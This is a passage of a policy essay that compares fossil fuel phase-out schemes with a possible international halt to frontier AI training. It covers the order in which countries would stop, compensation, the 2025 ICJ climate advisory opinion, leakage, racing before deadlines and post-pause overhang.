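The proposals made around the Santa Marta conference in April 2026 were less detailed. Greenpeace's *A Just Transition Away from Fossil Fuels* gave separate timelines for developed and developing countries, broadly in line with the 2023 dates for production. *A Fair Fossil Fuel Phase-Out Is Feasible* (Wewerinke-Singh, Bagchi et al., 2026), a briefing for the conference, proposes immediate moratoria on expansion and binding schedules for decline in rich, high-emitting countries. Poorer countries could go more slowly, but would have to show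 that any new project had a time limit and no good alternative.

Brazil's global road map, presented at COP31 in November, lets countries set their own pace. World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026) says the road map contains a diagnostic tool, the Belém Readiness Index, and actions through 2033 that governments can match to their needs. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil hands the world a manual for quitting fossil fuels* (2026) points out that Brazil, itself an oil producer, has yet to apply the road map at home.

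### Why producers object

Rich producers reject the early dates. Norway's government says it will develop rather than dismantle its petroleum industry, and argues that Europe needs a reliable supplier. Staged dates can win support, however. IISD's *Countries Must Phase Out Oil and Gas Production—and Quickly* describes a growing consensus that coal power should end by 2030 in developed countries and by 2040 or 2050 in developing ones. But many rich countries were already abandoning coal because they had cheaper alternatives, whereas Norway still makes a lot of money from oil and gas.

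Late end dates create a different problem, because a company may read "2050" as permission to open a field in a poor country now. If the field takes ten years to develop, it has little more than a decade to repay its cost, and the government may be left with the debts. Calverley and Anderson and the Civil Society Equity Review both try to prevent this by proposing to ban new fields everywhere at once. The ban fits the carbon budget but is hard on countries such as Mozambique that are only beginning to produce, because a late end date is worth much less to a country with few existing fields.

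Low-cost producers say they should be the last to stop. Saudi Arabia's energy minister reportedly predicted in 2021 that the kingdom would be the last producer left. Its oil is among the cheapest to extract, so the argument has some merit for consumers. But letting these producers stop last would leave importers relying on a few Gulf states, which looks less attractive after the 2026 disruption in the Strait of Hormuz. Tom Athanasiou, in *A Fossil Fuel Phaseout?* (2026), grants that a phase-out threatens the Saudi economy. He puts the deeper blame on rich countries, whose refusal to pay their fair shares gives every opponent an excuse.

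### Four orders for halting AI

Under the fossil fuel principles, the United States would be the first country to stop frontier scaling, because its companies have done most of the work at the frontier and its economy is large and varied. DeepSeek came close to the leaders with far less compute, but such efficiency is no reason to let a developer stop last, because efficient methods bring dangerous capabilities within reach of more people.

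| Order | Who gains | Who would refuse | Gap between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders stop first | China and other followers | The United States | Closes, then probably reverses |
| Everyone stops at once | The United States, which keeps its lead | China, unless it gets something in return | Stays roughly as it is |
| Followers are barred, leaders keep what they have | The recognized leaders | Every country with ambitions to catch up | Depends on whether China counts as a leader |
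| Everyone may rise to a common ceiling | China, France and other followers | The United States | Closes |

One option is for the leaders to stop first. DeepSeek is only months behind American developers, so an American halt longer than that could give China the lead. Chinese developers might slow down without newer American models to learn from, but no president would want to rely on that. A short American pause, with a clear invitation to China to match it, would be less risky.

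If every country stopped at once, each would keep its existing models and stop training better ones. China would be agreeing to stay in second place, with fewer advanced chips. It would probably want inspections of American data centers and easier access to chips in exchange. Countries with no frontier developer would give up little in the short run.

An AI treaty could bar only the countries behind the leaders, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty barred other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but didn't stop the recognized powers from building more. The world's stockpile grew for almost two decades after that treaty opened for signature in 1968. If an AI treaty recognized both the United States and China as leaders but put no firm limit on their training, they could go on racing with fewer competitors. If it recognized only the United States, China would not sign. A version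 that also froze the leaders would avoid the race but leave other countries permanently dependent on them.

Under a common ceiling, developers could keep training until they reached it. This seems fair to those that are behind, but more developers would have frontier models, which would create more chances for theft or misuse. The ceiling would also have to limit capabilities, because DeepSeek's newer methods could probably produce a far more capable model than Grok 4 with the same compute.

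A simultaneous halt looks the most workable of the four. The United States would give up further progress but keep its present position, and China's objections are at least negotiable.

### When the last producer matters most

Calverley and Anderson can move 29 billion tonnes from rich producers to poor ones because the climate responds to the total. If producer *i* emits *eᵢ* tonnes a year for *Tᵢ* years, warming depends on

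e₁T₁ + e₂T₂ + … + eₙTₙ

A longer *T* for Iraq can be offset by a shorter one for Norway. Every early closure helps, even if others continue.

Some of the danger from AI may behave similarly. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If four developers stop immediately and the fifth continues, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Under these assumptions, a staggered halt would be well worth having.

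The result changes if the danger begins at some level of capability, *c\**, beyond which nobody can control the model. What matters then is whether

max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) ≥ c\*

where *cᵢ* is the most capable model that developer *i* builds before stopping. If the last developer crosses the threshold, the others' restraint has only bought time. The sixteen years between the first and last oil dates would be absurd here, since even one extra year would let the last developer use about five times as much training compute at recent growth rates.

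Nobody knows which model is more accurate, and the chance of catastrophe could also rise steadily with capability. Given that uncertainty, an agreement should not let any frontier developer stop later because its country is poorer or more dependent on AI. Countries could still pay different amounts. This would drop Muttitt and Kartha's rule about who stops fastest but keep their rule about sharing costs.

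### What states without frontier AI could claim

Countries that have never trained a frontier model would still give up the option to do so. They also bear some of the risk from other countries' models without having agreed to it, and their citizens wrote some of the text those models were trained on. These are reasonable grounds for claiming compensation, though none of them implies an obvious amount.

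The Civil Society Equity Review insists that nobody has a right to extract fossil fuels, but that people do have a right to the energy services they need for development and a decent life. An AI treaty could make the same distinction. A country would have no right to train a dangerous model, but it could claim access to the translation, medical advice or teaching that permitted models provide.

Access to models is the cheapest thing to offer, because serving another user costs little compared with training a model. It is also the easiest to take away, as foreign customers learned when the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models. A serious promise of access would let countries run permitted models on computers they control. Security concerns would limit this to models whose theft their owners could tolerate.

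Computing power would give countries more independence, provided they accepted inspections. But chips need electricity, and Greenpeace reports that more than 666 million people have none at home. It also reports that low-income countries and sub-Saharan Africa have about 40 watts of renewable capacity per person, compared with over 1,100 in developed countries. For some governments, a share of a data center in a neighboring country would be more useful than a shipment of chips.

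**A share of revenue** would be the most flexible option, since a government could spend it on whatever its people needed, but it might not raise much. A 1% levy on Nvidia's sales of about $130 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 would have raised $1.3 billion, or roughly 20 cents for each person outside the United States and China. Ten times as much would be about $2 each. The levy should also fall on existing services, so that poor countries have no stake in new frontier models.

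Countries without frontier AI may have to withhold something to win a share of its benefits. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the World Health Organization's members adopted a framework under which manufacturers help pay for preparedness and promise some of their vaccines or other products. States without frontier AI have nothing as scarce to withhold, but a large group of them could make access to their markets and public data depend on a share of the benefits. Brazil or India could probably negotiate such terms alone, while Chad would need to join a group.

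## Using international law: the 2025 climate advisory opinion

Countries with little to withhold from more powerful countries can still ask a court what those countries owe them. Pacific island states did this over climate change. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, answered that every government has a legal duty to help protect the climate. A country worried about frontier AI could try the same approach, although it would have much less law to rely on.

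### From a classroom to The Hague

Palau and the Marshall Islands tried unsuccessfully to bring climate change to the International Court of Justice in 2011, according to IDDRI, a French research institute. Students in a law class at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu revived the idea in 2019, frustrated by the gap between what governments promised in climate treaties and what they did. Vanuatu's government took their proposal to other Pacific leaders, and the campaign spread beyond the region. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion. The request had 132 co-sponsors and passed without a vote.

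An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question from a UN body. The Court can decide a lawsuit between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, but the Assembly can request an opinion whether or not the states most affected agree. *Not Just a Participation Trophy* (Hofbauer, 2023) points out that international court procedure mostly serves states pursuing their own disputes. A request like Vanuatu's is therefore one of the few ways to bring a global danger before an international court.

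The drawback is that an advisory opinion binds nobody. It carries weight because it gives the Court's view of law that already binds states.

### What the Court found

The Assembly asked what states must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what legal consequences they face if they cause significant harm. The judges were unanimous, which had happened in only four of the Court's 28 earlier advisory opinions, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States*.

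The *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) draws on several kinds of law. Under the Paris Agreement, countries must submit climate plans that together could limit warming to 1.5°C. Human rights law and the law of the sea add duties. Customary law, the rules that states follow as binding even without a treaty, requires every state to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate with others. The Court rejected some governments' argument that the climate treaties had displaced these older rules, so the United States still has these duties even though it left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

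A state breaks the duty to prevent harm if it fails to take the measures within its power, not merely because harm occurs. Lawyers call this standard due diligence. It requires a government to pass and enforce suitable laws, follow the best available science, assess the risks of large projects, and sometimes warn and consult other countries. Rich states must do more than poor ones. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" because scientists have established the danger so firmly.

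Paragraph 427 applies this reasoning to fossil fuels. A state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate, including by producing fossil fuels, granting exploration licences or providing subsidies, "may constitute an internationally wrongful act". The wrongful act would be the breach of the state's obligations, not the emissions themselves.

A state that breaks its duty must stop doing so, which may mean revoking the measures that caused the breach. Any other state can demand this, even one that has suffered no injury, because all states have an interest in protecting the climate. Compensation is harder to get, because an injured state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its losses.

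### What the Court did not say

The Court did not order an end to new extraction or say that every new licence is illegal, and it declined to judge any particular country. Amnesty International's *How Vanuatu’s proposed UN climate change resolution may shift climate accountability* (2026) omits the Court's "may" when it lists among the opinion's key points that failing to phase out fossil fuels, including through any continued exploration, "constitutes a wrongful act". The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *International Court of Justice declares states have obligation to address fossil fuels* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that the opinion has "significant implications" for present and future production.

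Two of the judges, Dalveer Bhandari and Sarah Cleveland, went further. They wrote in a joint declaration, quoted in Foster's *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, that fossil fuel production is "on a collision course" with the scientific consensus. But a declaration gives only the views of the judges who sign it.

The opinion gives the fossil fuel treaty campaign a reason to call for negotiations, but it doesn't oblige states to sign a treaty. The Court said that states must make good-faith efforts to act collectively and may need new treaty obligations if the existing ones no longer serve their purpose. It also said that they "are not required to conclude treaties".

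Critics found the opinion too general. Papadaki's *In a general manner* (2026) notes that two of the Court's judges compared it to the oracle at Delphi. One of them, Georg Nolte, wondered whether people would wrongly take it as encouragement to sue when political will was lacking. Papadaki thinks the generality may have made the opinion more useful to the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps develop and codify international law. The Commission has already drawn on the opinion in its work on due diligence. Papadaki may be right, but the opinion still gives an energy minister little guidance on whether to license a particular field.

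### How courts and governments have used it

National courts began citing the opinion within months. In September 2025 the Federal Court of Canada held that it could hear a climate claim by two houses of the Wet'suwet'en, an Indigenous people. It cited the opinion in finding that the claim might rest on customary international law, according to IGSD's *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court*. Pindham and Bradeen also trace the opinion's influence in Dutch and French rulings. American courts have been less receptive. McGill International Review's *International Climate Change Rulings Show First Signs of Success* describes a judge who accepted that President Trump's executive orders would raise emissions and harm young people's health but did not consider the opinion.

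Vanuatu then returned to the General Assembly with a resolution to put the opinion into practice. The first draft asked governments to phase out the extraction and burning of fossil fuels in a "rapid, just and quantified" way. According to Drilled, a climate news outlet, the sponsors replaced the phase-out wording with "transition away", which Vanuatu's climate justice envoy called a "major concession". They also dropped a proposed register of climate damage after objections from the United States, China, the EU, Japan and several oil producers, PINA reported.

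On 20 May 2026 the Assembly adopted the weaker text by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The opponents were Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*. The American delegate objected that the resolution treated the Court's non-binding conclusions as obligations. The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) calls on all states to comply with the duties the Court identified and asks the Secretary-General to report on ways to advance compliance. It does not mention new extraction licences.

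The resolution included the phrase "transitioning away from fossil fuels", which COP31 could not agree on six months later. The 141 votes in favor would have been more than a two-thirds majority at the COP. But the resolution was not binding and covered many other subjects, so the governments that supported it might not have voted against Saudi Arabia at COP31.

### Would the same reasoning cover AI?

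Legal scholars have written little about states' duties over catastrophic AI risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires governments to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. Their article came out four months before the climate opinion, which supports only part of their argument. The Court used precaution to help decide how careful a state must be, not as a separate source of duties.

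Another possible legal basis for limiting frontier AI is the duty to prevent cross-border harm. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged land in Washington State. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships, because a state must not knowingly let its territory be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". That rule is not limited to pollution, so it might cover a cyberattack or an epidemic that an AI model made possible. But the climate opinion is about the environment, and governments disagree about whether a similar duty binds them in cyberspace.

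Foreseeability is easier to establish. The Court considers probability and severity together, so a fairly small chance of an enormous disaster could count. It also says a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, so neither could easily claim it had no warning.

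AI lacks an agreed body of science. Governments on all sides of the climate case accepted the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available evidence, and those reports described harm already happening. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have no consensus on whether AI threatens human survival. The UN's new panel of AI experts could eventually narrow the disagreement, but until then a court would have little basis for a standard as stringent as the one for climate change.

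The reasoning about private companies applies well to AI. A government can be responsible without owning the coal plant or AI laboratory, because the breach is its own failure to regulate. In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable two models within hours, so the US government could hardly say it had no means of control. But this reasoning matters only if a court first accepts that the duty to prevent harm covers AI.

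A court would also need a way to judge how much regulation is enough. For climate change, it can look to the Paris Agreement and COP decisions. For frontier AI, it would find mostly voluntary declarations. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding AI treaty in 2024, but as Druzin and colleagues point out, it does not specifically address the risk of extinction. Without agreed standards, a government could argue that voluntary testing was diligent enough. The lack of a treaty regime is probably the biggest gap in the argument.

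Causation could be easier or harder to prove for AI than for climate change. Nearly 200 countries contribute to warming, whereas investigators might trace an AI disaster to one company's model. But if a criminal had used a published model, the government of the developer's country would blame the criminal, and the best evidence might be in the developer's private records. A state can break its duty without causing damage, so other countries could in principle demand better regulation before a disaster. That would be the only useful remedy for outcomes as bad as human extinction, after which no one could receive compensation.

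Enforcing even that remedy would be difficult. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China does not accept it either. Another country could sue them there only with their consent or under a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over the dispute.

### Asking the Court about AI

As of early December 2026, no government or campaign appears to have proposed an advisory opinion on AI. A country such as Costa Rica could start by drafting a question with partners from several regions. Vanuatu's partners for the 2026 resolution included Barbados, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore (Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). The sponsors would then need a majority in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43 to ask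 the Court about nuclear weapons, over the objections of the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

The Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons shows what could go wrong with a request about AI. The judges split seven to seven on the central point, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court said that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but that it could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. A similar exception for AI would suit the United States and China, which could both argue that falling behind threatened their security.

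The judges did agree in 1996 that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands later tried to enforce this duty by suing nuclear-armed states. In 2016 the Court dismissed the three cases that had gone ahead, against Britain, India and Pakistan, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the cases were filed.

An advisory opinion on AI could also be clear but unhelpful. If the Court said that current law requires only reasonable care, governments could cite the opinion to defend their existing voluntary tests. An opinion would also take time. The climate opinion came nearly 28 months after the request, and at its recent pace, training compute would grow about fortyfold in that time.

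Sponsors should ask the Court what a government must do before it lets a company train a model that could seriously harm other countries, rather than whether frontier training is legal. The Court is very unlikely to outlaw large training runs, since it did not declare new oil fields illegal even with decades of climate science and treaties to draw on. But it might well say that the government should assess the danger, supervise the company and warn its neighbors. That would fall far short of a halt, but it would give other countries a legal reason to ask what American and Chinese developers were planning.

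Deep-sea mining offers a useful precedent. Nauru wanted to sponsor a company that hoped to mine the international seabed, but worried about liability if something went wrong. In 2010, at Nauru's prompting, the International Seabed Authority asked a chamber of the UN's law of the sea tribunal what sponsoring states had to do. The chamber answered within nine months, before commercial mining had begun. It said sponsors must supervise their companies with due diligence and take precautions even where the harm is uncertain.

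Those judges could rely on a treaty and detailed mining rules. An advisory opinion on AI would probably be more useful once governments had agreed on at least a modest treaty about assessing and reporting large training runs.

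## Whether limits push production elsewhere or bring it forward

Neither a court opinion nor a treaty is likely to bind every producer. If one country limits its output, foreign producers may sell more to fill the gap, an effect called leakage. Owners who expect a limit may also sell more before it takes effect. Economists have studied both effects for oil. There is less evidence for AI, where leakage could work differently because people can copy models.

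### How much other producers replace

Suppose a small producer withdraws q barrels from a world market of Q barrels, and the price rises by a fraction x. The supply elasticity, s, is the percentage by which other producers raise output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, d, is the percentage by which consumers cut back. Other producers therefore add sxQ barrels and consumers give up dxQ. Together these changes must make up for the missing barrels:

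q = sxQ + dxQ

The share of the cut that other producers replace is then

sxQ / q = s / (s + d)

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, averaged published estimates and got 0.42 for the elasticity of supply (s) and 0.33 for the elasticity of demand (d). The share of a cut that other producers replace is therefore 0.42 / 0.75, or 56%. If a country stopped producing 100,000 barrels a day in a world that uses 100 million, the price would rise by about 0.13%. Other producers would add 56,000 barrels a day, and the world would burn 44,000 fewer.

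Prest and colleagues ran 1.53 million simulations of withdrawing oil from production, with different elasticities and types of oil, and emissions fell in nearly 99% of them. The typical net saving was 40–50% of the emissions from the withdrawn oil. Some supporters of American drilling have claimed that other countries would replace every barrel, but that would happen only if consumers ignored prices entirely or producers could supply unlimited oil at today's price.

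| Study | Limit | Share of the saving lost |
|---|---|---|
| Prest and colleagues | One barrel withdrawn | About 56% |
| Fæhn and colleagues | Less Norwegian oil | 55% through the oil market, 65% in all |
| Ahlvik and colleagues | A production tax in OECD countries only | 16–37% in the first five years, 47–73% over the century |

The Norwegian estimate comes from Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*. Their total is higher mainly because some consumers switch from oil to coal and gas. Even so, they found that Norway should make about two thirds of its contribution to global emission cuts by producing less oil, because some ageing fields earn so little that closing them costs almost nothing. Relying only on cuts in Norwegian fuel use would more than double the cost of Norway's contribution.

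The newest estimate comes from *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026), which uses 84 changes to oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019. Raising a tax by one percentage point reduced exploration by 2.6%. Companies did not seem to move that exploration to other countries, so leakage would come mostly through the world price. This leakage grows over time because producers outside the OECD need years to find and develop new fields.

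Studies of American federal land also find that limiting leases would bring a net cut in emissions. In SEI's *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits*, the lead researcher, Peter Erickson, says that ending new leases would cut global emissions by more than 100 million tonnes in 2030, after allowing for the fuel that would replace the lost production. He later raised the estimate to 280 million tonnes a year. Resources for the Future's *How Much Would Expanding Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Carbon* finds that leasing at the fastest recent pace would add 1.2 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2050.

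Leakage therefore justifies roughly halving the savings that campaigners claim for a national ban, but not dismissing the ban. A wider ban would leave fewer producers to replace the lost output. *The Case for Banning Oil Exploration* (Coulomb, d'Agrain and Henriet, 2026) estimates that a worldwide exploration ban would avoid 114 billion tonnes of emissions if carbon prices stayed low, and that a ban covering only the OECD and BRICS countries would still bring large benefits.

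### The green paradox

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in *Public Policies against Global Warming* (2008) that if oil owners expect climate policy to reduce future demand, they will extract their oil sooner. He called this the green paradox.

Suppose oil owners have 100 barrels to sell over two periods. Extraction costs nothing, interest is zero, and the price in each period is $100 minus the number of barrels sold. Owners sell 50 barrels in each period at $50, because they would move barrels to whichever period had the higher price. If the government announces a $20 tax on each barrel sold in the second period, owners move sales forward until they receive the same amount per barrel in both periods. They sell 60 barrels in the first period and 40 in the second, and receive $40 for each after tax. People still burn 100 barrels, but they burn ten of them earlier.

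A production cap can prevent this. If the government limits sales to 45 barrels now and 35 later, owners cannot move any forward, and 20 barrels stay in the ground. But the cap has to apply from the start. If it limited only later sales, to 30 barrels, owners would sell 70 now, which is worse than under the tax.

Owners in countries that don't plan a cap have the opposite incentive. Hagem and Storrøsten (2019), in *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage*, show that credibly announcing future production limits delays emissions abroad, because foreign owners expect prices to rise and save some oil for later.

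The two-period example assumes that owners eventually sell everything. Prest and colleagues consider the evidence for such models weak, since cheap alternatives could leave some oil permanently unsold. Producers also cannot easily speed up existing wells, and Ahlvik and colleagues found that taxes had no effect on output from conventional fields already operating. Producers who expect limits are more likely to rush to get permits and drill new wells. In late 2020, for example, oil companies stockpiled permits to drill on American federal land before Joe Biden, who had promised to stop new drilling there, became president.

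### Did oil markets react to climate bills?

The best test uses the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions but died in the Senate in 2010. People could bet on whether it would pass, so Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, compared the daily odds of passage with the price of oil for future delivery. When the odds rose, oil prices fell, including prices for delivery two years later. The amount of oil in storage also fell, whereas a temporary glut would normally increase it. Prices also dropped after two surprising pieces of court news that made limits on emissions more likely.

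Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by 2% in the short term. An earlier draft of their paper put the increase at 2–4%. Since the bill never passed, they had to infer this from prices. In *Green Expectations*, Lemoine (2017) found a similar effect in coal markets and estimated that the Senate's deliberations alone may have added more than 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. But the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened at about the time the bill collapsed, so it is hard to separate their effects.

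The paradox therefore seems real but small. These tests concern policies to reduce fuel use, so they do not show how producers would respond to a treaty on extraction.

### Limiting supply and demand together

When a group of countries burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Cutting production instead raises the price, which leads other countries to produce more. Asheim, Fæhn and colleagues (2019), in *The case for a supply-side climate treaty*, point out that a group that cuts consumption and production by the same amount can leave the price unchanged, so other countries have no new reason to burn or produce more.

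They also describe a supply treaty as insurance for the Paris Agreement. If governments succeed in cutting demand, many new fields would lose money anyway, so banning them costs little. If governments fail, the ban costs producers profits but keeps the oil in the ground.

Asheim and Harstad (2026) add in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand* that a treaty that only limits demand makes fuel cheaper, so a country gains more by leaving. A treaty that only limits supply raises prices, which may persuade some exporters to join but, as Coulomb and colleagues note, also gives other producers a reason to stay out and sell more.

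### Training that moves abroad

A ban on large training runs is a demand-side policy in the chip market. Developers in member countries would need fewer chips, so prices would fall and developers elsewhere could buy more. As with oil, outsiders would take up a share d / (s + d) of the chips that members no longer wanted. Chip factories take years to build and cost too much to leave idle, so s is small in the short term. If s were 0.1 and d were 0.5, outsiders would take up 83%. They might use many of those chips for everyday services, but a training ban that did not cover chip sales could still help its members' rivals.

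Members would therefore need to restrict chip sales as well, and American export controls give some idea of how well that works. In December 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading American models because it had been trained with less compute. The next month Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%. Lin said serving customers used most of the company's computing power and left little for research.

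The controls have slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Some restricted chips have still reached China, and the controls have given China a stronger reason to make its own. As with oil, leakage will probably grow as producers outside the limits have time to add capacity.

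### Racing before a deadline

Developers would have more reason than oil companies to rush. An oil company that sells a barrel early has one less to sell later, but a developer that finishes a model just before a ban takes effect could sell access to it for years. The developer might also cut back on safety testing to meet the deadline.

Nuclear powers brought tests forward in 1958. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to suspend nuclear testing that autumn, and the United States carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before it stopped.

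Chinese companies have also bought chips and chipmaking machines ahead of export controls. China's share of ASML's sales of the machines rose from 14% in 2022 to about half in early 2024, as the Dutch government tightened its licensing rules, though this was partly because ASML was filling old orders. In the first three months of 2025, Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips, which the American government restricted that April. DeepSeek's success had also increased demand for chips.

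Developers could speed up only so much, because they are already buying chips about as fast as they can. Their quickest option would be to move chips from serving customers to research and training. OpenAI used about half its computing capacity to serve users in 2025, so it could at most have doubled the capacity it used for research and training. At recent rates, that doubling equals about five months of growth in training compute.

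Negotiators could reduce the incentive to race by backdating the limit. Finance ministers often make tax changes effective on the day they announce them, so that nobody can act first to avoid them. An AI treaty could prohibit the use of any model over the limit whose training began after negotiations opened. A developer that raced would then gain nothing unless the talks failed, although a government could still use such a model in secret. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would instead give developers plenty of time to race.

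### What builds up during a pause

A pause can also create an overhang, or stored capacity for progress. Manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so developers may be able to make a sudden jump when the pause ends.

Suppose a pause lasts two years. Without it, training compute would grow fivefold a year and better methods would make each operation three times as useful every year, for a combined 15-fold annual gain. During the pause, the stock of chips might keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how large a jump developers could make when the pause ends, and how long the same progress would normally take.

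| During the two years | Jump when the pause ends | Normal time for that progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve as usual | 56 times | 18 months |
| Methods improve 1.5-fold a year, chips as usual | 14 times | 12 months |
| The stock of chips stays fixed, methods as usual | 9 times | 10 months |
| The stock of chips stays fixed, methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 2.3 times | 4 months |

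In the first case, a two-year pause would delay AI by only about six months in the end. People would still get two years to prepare, but they would then face 18 months of progress at once, with no intermediate models in which to spot new dangers.

Methods would probably improve more slowly, because researchers learn from large experiments. Using this assumption, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker forecast that AI progress would slow roughly in line with compute growth. However, they modeled a slowdown, not a halt, and assumed that AI systems could not keep improving themselves through better software alone.

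The nuclear test pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and exploded more than 50 devices in just over two months, including the most powerful bomb ever detonated. Its scientists had continued to design weapons during the pause.

The simplest precaution is to end an AI pause by raising the training limit in small steps and testing the models at each one. Governments could also cap chip production, but that would hold back ordinary AI services. A third option is to let one international laboratory continue frontier research under supervision, so that development never has to restart suddenly. However, that laboratory could build something dangerous or have its models stolen.

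### One defector could supply everyone

When Norway cuts its oil production, many other producers each replace a little of it, and they have to pay to extract every extra barrel. A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, so if one developer outside a treaty trained a more powerful model and published its weights, anyone with enough chips could run it. In the leakage formula, s would then be extremely large, and the share replaced would approach 100%.

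Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that openly available models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. If that lag continued and only the leading closed developers halted, an open model would soon be at the frontier, and the next advance might be available to everyone.

Nobody can copy a model that does not exist yet, and open developers that learn from the leaders might slow down if the leaders stopped. Training the next model would still take a large number of advanced chips, which only a handful of companies can make. Even a copied model needs chips to run, so a defector could release the model file to everyone and still lack the chips to run it for them all.

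An AI halt could therefore have no leakage for years and then lose nearly all its effect in a day. Inspectors would have to catch every developer, so control over advanced chips matters more to an AI treaty than the number of countries that sign it.

### Should societies adapt instead?

Some researchers think governments should rely less on limits. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024 that limits become less effective as the number of AI developers grows, and that societies should put more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm a given AI capability can do. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could check orders for dangerous sequences, and banks could stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

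Many of these measures would be worth funding even if AI stopped improving. They also protect people from models that already exist, which a halt to new training cannot do.

The growing number of developers is a less convincing argument against limits, because it is also a reason to act soon, while only a few companies can train a frontier model and a few others can make the chips. A limit that eventually fails could still give people time to adapt. Without one, they may have only about three months between a closed model and an open one that matches it. A software company can fix a serious flaw in that time, but a hospital may need years to replace old equipment, and a new vaccine usually takes longer than three months to develop and distribute.

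Climate campaigners had a similar argument. In 1992 Al Gore dismissed adaptation to warming as a kind of laziness, and many environmentalists worried that sea walls would become an excuse to keep burning coal. The Paris Agreement now includes goals for both adaptation and emissions. AI developers could also use adaptation as an excuse, promising better defenses while they train the next model.

Adaptation also cannot deal with some dangers, such as a model that permanently took control away from people. For each danger, governments could estimate how long defenses would take to build and compare that with how soon the capability behind it is likely to spread. The case for a limit is strongest where defenses would come too late or no defense is known.
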